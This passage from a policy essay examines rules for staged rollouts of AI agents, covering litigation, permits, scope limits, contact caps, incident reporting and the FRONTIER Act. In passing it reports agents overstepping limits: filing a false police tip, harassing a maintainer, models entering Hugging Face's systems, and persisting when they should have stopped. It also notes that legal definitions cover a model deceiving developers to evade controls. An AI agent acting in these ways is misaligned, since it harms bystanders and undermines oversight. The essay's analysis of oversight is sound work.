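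Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under federal and California hacking laws. On 9 March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and to destroy the data they obtained, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Perplexity called the suit an attempt to suppress a competing product that undermined Amazon's advertising. Like the banks, Amazon had its own interests to protect, and it had launched shopping agents itself.

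The Ninth Circuit cancelled the order on 4 August. The hacking laws apply to a person who accesses a computer without permission, and Smith reasoned that the user was the one accessing Amazon, with the agent as a tool. Comet runs on the user's computer. It sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions from them, but those servers never contact Amazon's directly. Smith also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary users criminally liable for helping Perplexity. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place in September.

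Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, warns that retailers and publishers now face agent traffic that "no statute lets them bar". That overstates the ruling, which Smith limited to the laws and facts in this case. Amazon can still set terms of service for its customers and try to block the agent by technical means. A court might also rule differently if an agent's browser ran on the developer's servers, because the developer's own computers would then be contacting the website.

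The reasoning would help a developer running an internal evaluation even less. When Anthropic's agent filled in the Philadelphia police form, no customer had asked it to visit the site, so Anthropic could hardly have argued that a user was responsible for the visit.

### Who refuses for individuals?

A bank has a contract that tells customers what they may do, and security staff who can spot an agent. Amazon's employees spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet. A plumber or a volunteer programmer has no such staff or contract, and may not know they are dealing with an AI.

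Intermediaries can refuse some contact on bystanders' behalf. Email providers filter messages, telephone companies can block numbers, and platforms such as GitHub can remove accounts. A spam filter stopped the false murder tip without anyone at the police department having to recognise it. But a spam filter may let through a polite, well-written message from an experimental agent, and it may also block a useful one.

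An intermediary's refusal also becomes less like the individual's own choice when their interests differ. A telephone company might charge developers for access to its customers, and a bank might block agents to keep its deposits. People would have more control if they could both admit agents that the intermediary blocks and refuse agents that it admits. Banks have reason not to let customers admit blocked agents for payments while liability is unsettled, but that is no reason to stop customers from refusing agents the bank admits.

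Regulators can refuse a test on behalf of people who have no intermediary, as Californian emergency officials do when they order driverless cars out of an area. But regulators can act only if they know about a test, and nobody has to notify them before an ordinary booking agent starts calling restaurants. Until that changes, a restaurant's main protection is to tell the agent to stop calling, which works only if its developer has built it to comply.

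## Which of these rules would work for staged agent rollouts?

Limits on what an agent may do and how many people it may contact would need few changes to work for staged rollouts. Requiring a permit for each new version would not work because companies would replace the approved version too soon, and counts of human takeovers would be as misleading as they were for cars. The US laws and bills of 2026 deal mainly with catastrophes, so none of them covers an ordinary rollout such as the booking agent's.

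Most of the candidate rules come from driverless cars, and agents differ from cars in ways that matter:

- A crash is usually obvious, whereas a false form submission can look like a genuine one. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the Philadelphia tip.
- A company may change an agent's model, tools or instructions every week.
- A test car stays on roads that one state controls. An agent can phone, email or fill in forms in any state or country.
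- Cars mostly injure people, damage property or block streets. Agents can also lose a booking, insult a volunteer, delete records or mislead detectives, and no common unit covers all of these.
- No American agency issues permits for agents.

### A ladder of permits

A staged rollout of the booking agent might start with 200 volunteer restaurants, continue with 10,000 users and end with general release. Before each step, the company would have to show a regulator its results from the previous one.

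Collecting the results would take less time than the regulator's review. California asks for 50,000 test miles before a car goes driverless, and 10,000 users of the booking agent would produce that many contacts in less than two days. European authorities have 30 days to answer an application for a real-world test, and a company that updates its agent weekly would have replaced it four times by then.

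A permit could instead cover the agent's tasks, its number of contacts and the tests that every version must pass, leaving the company free to change the model. California does something similar for self-driving cars, requiring approval for a new area but not for new driving software. The drawback is that a new model can behave differently on every permitted task.

The same problem arises in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on the most advanced AI models. It would require a new public report whenever a developer makes a "substantial modification". The bill gives a new feature as one possible example and leaves the detailed criteria to a government official.

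A company calling restaurants nationwide might also need fifty permits if every state issued its own. Staged permits therefore seem worth the delay only for a few tasks where mistakes are severe, such as changing medical appointments.

### A defined scope

The operational design domain, which lists the conditions a car is designed for, transfers best. For the booking agent, it could read like this:

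- It may reserve one table per request, and may not make medical appointments.
- It may call only listed business numbers in one country, between 10 a.m. and 9 p.m.
- It may call the same number at most twice a day.
- It may not agree to a deposit above $50.

A list of permitted actions protects strangers better than a list of forbidden ones. In Philadelphia, the instructions barred several kinds of action but did not mention submitting forms. If they had allowed the agent only to read pages, the tip form would have been off limits even if no one had thought to forbid it.

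The company should enforce the scope in the agent's tools, because an agent may misread an instruction. The telephone software can block calls to numbers outside the scope whichever model is running, so the limit still holds after an update. It also holds if the agent starts other agents to do part of its task. Chan and colleagues warned in 2024 that nobody had a way to detect when an agent had done this, but a second agent would still have to use the same telephone line.

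Limiting an agent to a fixed scope makes it less useful. A user who wants to book a haircut as well as a restaurant table would have to wait until the company widened the scope. The rule is harder to write for a browser or coding agent, since people buy such agents to do things nobody listed in advance. A permitted action can still do harm, as when the agent calls a listed number that now belongs to a private person.

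### A person who approves actions

A safety driver watches one car, and the equivalent for the booking agent would be a company employee who approves each of its contacts. If each approval took 30 seconds, the first stage, with 30,000 contacts a day, would need 250 hours of review a day, or about 31 full-time reviewers. General release to a million users would need more than 3,000 reviewers.

Those reviewers would also have trouble staying alert. If one contact in 100,000 leads to serious harm, a reviewer who checks 960 contacts in a shift would see such a case about once every 104 working days. Uber's safety driver in Arizona was looking at a phone even though there was only one car to watch.

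Approval makes more sense for rare actions that are hard to undo. If one contact in 200 involved cancelling something or paying money, the first stage would produce 150 such cases a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take 25 hours a day, enough work for about three reviewers. Chan and colleagues similarly suggest that the company could pause unusually large transactions until the user confirms them, much as banks freeze suspicious payments. But when an action benefits the user at a stranger's expense, someone other than the user would have to review it.

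### Caps that a regulator can tighten

Companies already cap the number of users in a preview. To protect bystanders, they would instead cap the number of times agents contact people, both in total and per recipient. Software can enforce this cap within minutes, and it works the same way for any model.

California's 2026 rules let the DMV shrink a fleet without closing it down, which would also be useful for agent rollouts. A regulator with similar power could cut the booking agent from 30,000 contacts a day to 3,000 while the company investigated a fault. The rule would work better if the company announced beforehand what would trigger a cut, such as three confirmed cases of serious harm.

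However, a cap on each company's calls doesn't limit the total the restaurant receives. If 20 companies may each phone it twice a day, it could receive 40 calls a day. To limit the total, someone would have to count the calls from all the companies. Perhaps the telephone network could do this, but it would need a way to recognise an agent's call.

### Review scaled to risk

Matching review to risk lets a regulator spend less time on agents that book restaurant tables than on agents that book medical appointments. This requires a scale for risk, and each existing scale has a gap. Review under the Common Rule considers the risk to each research subject but not the total burden. The EU's categories depend on the field in which an agent works. American laws on frontier AI use thresholds based on computing power and money, although a cheap agent can make as many bad bookings as an expensive one.

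A scale for agents would need to measure at least how serious a likely mistake would be, how easily someone could reverse it and how many people the agent will contact. These do not combine into one score, because no number of lost restaurant reservations is as serious as a delayed cancer appointment. The regulator could instead base the level of review on the most serious task the agent is allowed to do. A company that excluded medical appointments would then qualify for a quick review, which would give it a reason to keep the agent's scope narrow.

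Even careful review of a short trial will miss some harms. Chan and colleagues describe an agent that continually finds, interviews and hires staff for a company. Bias in its choices might become visible only after a long time or when someone compares many companies that use such agents. A two-week stage could not reveal that bias, so for such tasks reviewers would have to check again long after general release.

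### Why a count of takeovers would mislead

Companies could report how often a person interrupts an agent, the equivalent of a disengagement. Suppose agents A and B each complete 100,000 tasks. Agent A shows every step on the screen, and its users interrupt 5,000 tasks. Agent B works in the background and sends a message when it finishes, and its users interrupt 200.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
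| Tasks | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Takeovers | 5,000 | 200 |
| Tasks per takeover | 20 | 500 |

Agent B may look 25 times better only because nobody was watching it. A company could improve its figure by hiding the stop button or giving its agent easier tasks, as a car company could by choosing easier roads.

The count would also miss harm that users have no reason to stop, such as the cost to a restaurant of a duplicate booking.

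Reports of abandoned tasks would correspond roughly to California's reports of stranded cars. They would reveal requests the agent left unresolved, such as a table it asked a restaurant to hold but never confirmed. But a low number is not necessarily good. In the security exercises of 2026, agents harmed outsiders partly because they kept going when they should have stopped. A company that wanted fewer abandoned tasks might train its agent to persist, which could make that problem worse.

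Both counts can help a company find faults in its product. Harm to bystanders per contact, broken down by task and version, is more relevant to deciding whether to widen a release. The breakdown by task avoids a flaw in the disengagement reports, which didn't give mileage for each type of road. To calculate this figure, the company still has to find out about the harm.

### One stage of the booking agent

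Suppose one contact in 100,000 causes serious harm, such as a cancelled appointment that delays someone's treatment. The company doesn't know this rate and is running the first stage to check that it is low enough. Over two weeks, the agent makes 420,000 contacts.

1. The expected number of serious cases is 420,000 ÷ 100,000, or 4.2.
2. If the cases are independent, the chance of having none is (1 − 1/100,000)^420,000. That is very close to e^−4.2, or 1.5%. The chance of at least one is therefore 98.5%.
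3. Now suppose the company hears about only a tenth of the cases. It can expect to learn of 0.42 cases, and the chance that it learns of at least one is 1 − e^−0.42, or 34%.
4. With a probability of about two in three, then, the company sees a clean record, although the most likely outcome is that the agent has seriously harmed several people.

Detection also affects what the company can conclude from a clean record. If it detects only a tenth of serious cases, 420,000 contacts with no detected cases provide as much evidence as 42,000 fully observed ones. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is then 3 ÷ 42,000, or 1 in 14,000. At general release, with three million contacts a day, the clean record could still be consistent with more than 200 serious cases daily. If the company assumed it had detected every case, it would calculate a bound of about 1 in 140,000, which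 is too low because the real rate here is 1 in 100,000.

The company can improve its chances by running a bigger test or by hearing about more of the harm.

| Contacts | Share of harm detected | Expected serious cases | Chance of learning of at least one | Bound if it learns of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 420,000 | All | 4.2 | 98.5% | 1 in 140,000 |
| 420,000 | Half | 4.2 | 88% | 1 in 70,000 |
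| 420,000 | A tenth | 4.2 | 34% | 1 in 14,000 |
| 4,200,000 | A tenth | 42 | 98.5% | 1 in 140,000 |

A test ten times as large makes up for poor detection, but about 42 people suffer serious harm during the test instead of about four. Better detection gives the company the same information without harming more people. Giving bystanders a way to report harm may therefore matter more than enlarging the sample.

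Such a channel could be simple. At the end of each call, the agent could give a telephone number and a short reference code, and the company could follow up with a text message if the recipient has a mobile phone. If one contact in 200 led to a message, the company would receive 2,100 in two weeks. Handling them at ten minutes each would take 350 hours, or the work of four to five full-time employees. Some messages would be mistaken or malicious, so someone would have to check them before they counted.

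But people can report only the harm they notice and connect with the agent. The company can partly correct for this by asking a random sample of recipients what happened. If ordinary mistakes occur once in 1,000 contacts, a sample of 20,000 would turn up about 20. Checking how many of those the company already knew about would give a rough detection rate, although people may report a delayed surgery more readily than a lost restaurant booking.

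The calculation also treats the cases as independent, but a single fault in an update could affect every contact of one kind on the same day. The company might see no cases for 13 days and many on the fourteenth.

### Identifiers that lead back to the agent

A bystander who wants to report a driverless car can usually note its number plate. Chan and colleagues proposed a comparable identifier for AI agents, attached to what an agent does. It might be a watermark in an image or a line in the technical header of a request to a website. It can show only that an agent is involved, or identify the particular agent.

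A particular identifier can lead to an "agent card", a record that includes the agent's intended scope and permissions, the evaluations and past incidents of its underlying system, and the companies responsible for it. A regulator that received complaints about an agent could look up its card and tell the company running the agent to investigate or shut it down. For the booking agent, the spoken reference code could serve as the identifier. A restaurant would quote the code, and the company would use it to find the call, the version of the agent and the user.

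The card could also compromise the user's privacy. As more people delegate their affairs to agents, records of the agents' actions will reveal what those people do, and Chan and colleagues warn that governments or companies could use the records for surveillance. They propose giving each party only the detail it needs. The restaurant would need to know which company to contact, but not necessarily which other restaurants the user had tried that evening.

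Identifiers work only if companies attach them, and some, like Perplexity, would rather not make their agents easy to block. Anyone running a downloaded model on a home computer can leave the identifier out. A rule on identifiers might therefore not have exposed the anonymous operator of the agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer.

The EU's disclosure rules do not require a code that would let a bystander trace the call. California's frontier AI law and the FRONTIER Act do not require agents to carry identifiers.

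### Incident reporting in California and New York

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train "frontier models" with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

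The law counts only these events as critical safety incidents:

- someone tampers with, steals or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in doing so shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

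A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If each spoiled reservation caused $100 in damage, the booking agent would have to spoil more than ten million to cross the damage threshold. The false tip in Philadelphia and the approaches to open-source maintainers injured nobody, so California's developers would probably not have had to report them either.

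Members of the public can also file reports, through a portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, but they must explain why the event qualifies. The reports are exempt from public records requests (CalMatters, 2025), and the state may remove what companies call trade secrets before legislators see them. The agency's first annual report to the legislature is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

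A less prominent clause comes closer to what bystanders need by requiring a developer that releases a new frontier model to publish a way for people to contact the developer. A restaurant could use that contact to complain about a booking agent if it knew whose model the agent ran on. The clause doesn't require the developer to reply, and it doesn't apply to a company that builds an agent on someone else's model.

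New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's law, but *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that New York shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. The act covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The public can report incidents, as in California, but IRMI notes that the law gives individuals no right to sue.

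### The federal bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had entered Hugging Face's systems. In a statement from Obernolte's office, co-sponsor Erin Houchin called that break-in "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

Unlike California's law, the bill would require developers to report loss of control over a model even if nobody got hurt, so the Hugging Face break-in would probably count. A developer would have 72 hours to report from when it had good reason to believe an incident had occurred, so the deadline would not apply to a developer that never checked its logs.

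The bill does not define loss of control. In comments on an earlier federal proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) noted that a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. Kelley (2026) reported in August, in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, that Suhas Subramanyam, another co-sponsor, wanted to add language on containing models during tests.

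Despite Houchin's words, the reports would remain mostly confidential. Developers would file them with a new official in the Commerce Department, who would publish no details and would send Congress and the president anonymised totals once a year from 2028. The official would have to review developers' reports but could ignore those from the public. For bystanders, that is the weakest part of the bill, because in several of the 2026 cases they knew something was wrong before the tester did.

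Large developers would also have to register every year and pay a fee. This is the closest thing to a permit, but developers would register by naming their owners, offices and contacts, and would not have to show that a model was safe. The Commerce Department could suspend or restrict a model by emergency order, but only to prevent an imminent catastrophe.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
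| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force from January 2027 | Before Congress |
| Deadline for most incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Can the public report? | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the government need not review it |
| Does it require outside audits? | No | No | Yes, for large developers |
| Does it cover mistaken bookings? | No | No | No |

The FRONTIER Act has made little visible progress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its introduction and referral to two committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that 11 AI bills came out of committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. A separate House bill from June would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Reports that a model could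 help an attacker would not show how often an agent makes ordinary mistakes, such as booking the wrong evening.

If the FRONTIER Act passed, it would override state laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. But the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that states could still regulate how companies deploy and use AI. A state could probably require agents that make calls to give a reference code or respect a cap, even though it could no longer write its own rules on catastrophic risk.

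### Licensing the evaluators

The FRONTIER Act would also license the outside organisations that check AI companies. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed evaluator. At least every six months, the evaluator would send a report to the government and the company at the same time. To get a licence, it would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, and it could lose the licence if its methods became obsolete.

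These terms are stronger than those for the assessors now working inside OpenAI and Anthropic. An evaluator that thought a catastrophe was imminent would have to report it to the government within 72 hours, whereas Transluce can take a disagreement only as far as OpenAI's leadership and board.

Anthropic circulated a rival draft bill that would let evaluators certify themselves (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI objected that auditors would then compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". After criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft's wording on state laws (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Licensing evaluators would reduce the pressure Bullock describes but not remove it, because developers would still choose their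 own evaluators under the FRONTIER Act.

Licensed evaluators would assess catastrophic risks, so they would have no duty to ask restaurants about missed bookings. Someone could extend licensed evaluation to ordinary rollouts, but if a company updated its agent weekly, a report every six months would cover about 26 versions. An evaluator could more usefully check whether the company's complaints channel works, for instance by reporting invented problems and seeing how the company handles them.

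### Would permits do more harm than good?

Opponents of permits can argue that delay hurts the bystanders whom permits are meant to protect. In the earlier example, with invented figures, each call left a restaurant 60 cents better off on average. At general release, that comes to $1.8 million a day, so a 30-day wait for approval would cost restaurants $54 million. Some of that money would only have moved from one restaurant to another, but the net loss could still be large.

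Whether to wait depends on the failure rate, which nobody knows before the test. If the agent failed once in 20 calls, restaurants would lose $4.30 a call, or $12.9 million a day, and four days of general release would cost them nearly as much as the month's delay. Waiting makes sense while the rate is uncertain and the possible loss is large, but the case for it is much weaker once a smaller stage with good detection has shown that the rate is low.

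Companies also complain about the burden of audits. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes an objection to the "aggressive auditing regime" in a June draft of federal legislation. Daryl Flack of the security firm Avella responds to this kind of complaint in the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*, arguing that if people treat everything that slows development as a barrier to innovation, companies may leave security and accountability until afterwards.

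The worry about large firms is harder to dismiss. If an application cost $200,000, a company with a million users would pay 20 cents per user, and a start-up with 10,000 users would pay $20. OpenAI has endorsed mandatory audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The FRONTIER Act would exempt small developers from audits, so any suspicion a smaller competitor has about that endorsement seems misplaced.

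Exempting small companies would not work as well for booking agents. A start-up with ten employees can rent a model and phone as many restaurants as a company a hundred times its size. A threshold based on the number of contacts would fit the risk better. Below, say, 1,000 contacts a day, a company might only have to name itself on each call and accept complaints. Above that, it could file a short notice of its scope and caps and start without waiting for approval. The regulator would keep the power to cut its calls if complaints came in.
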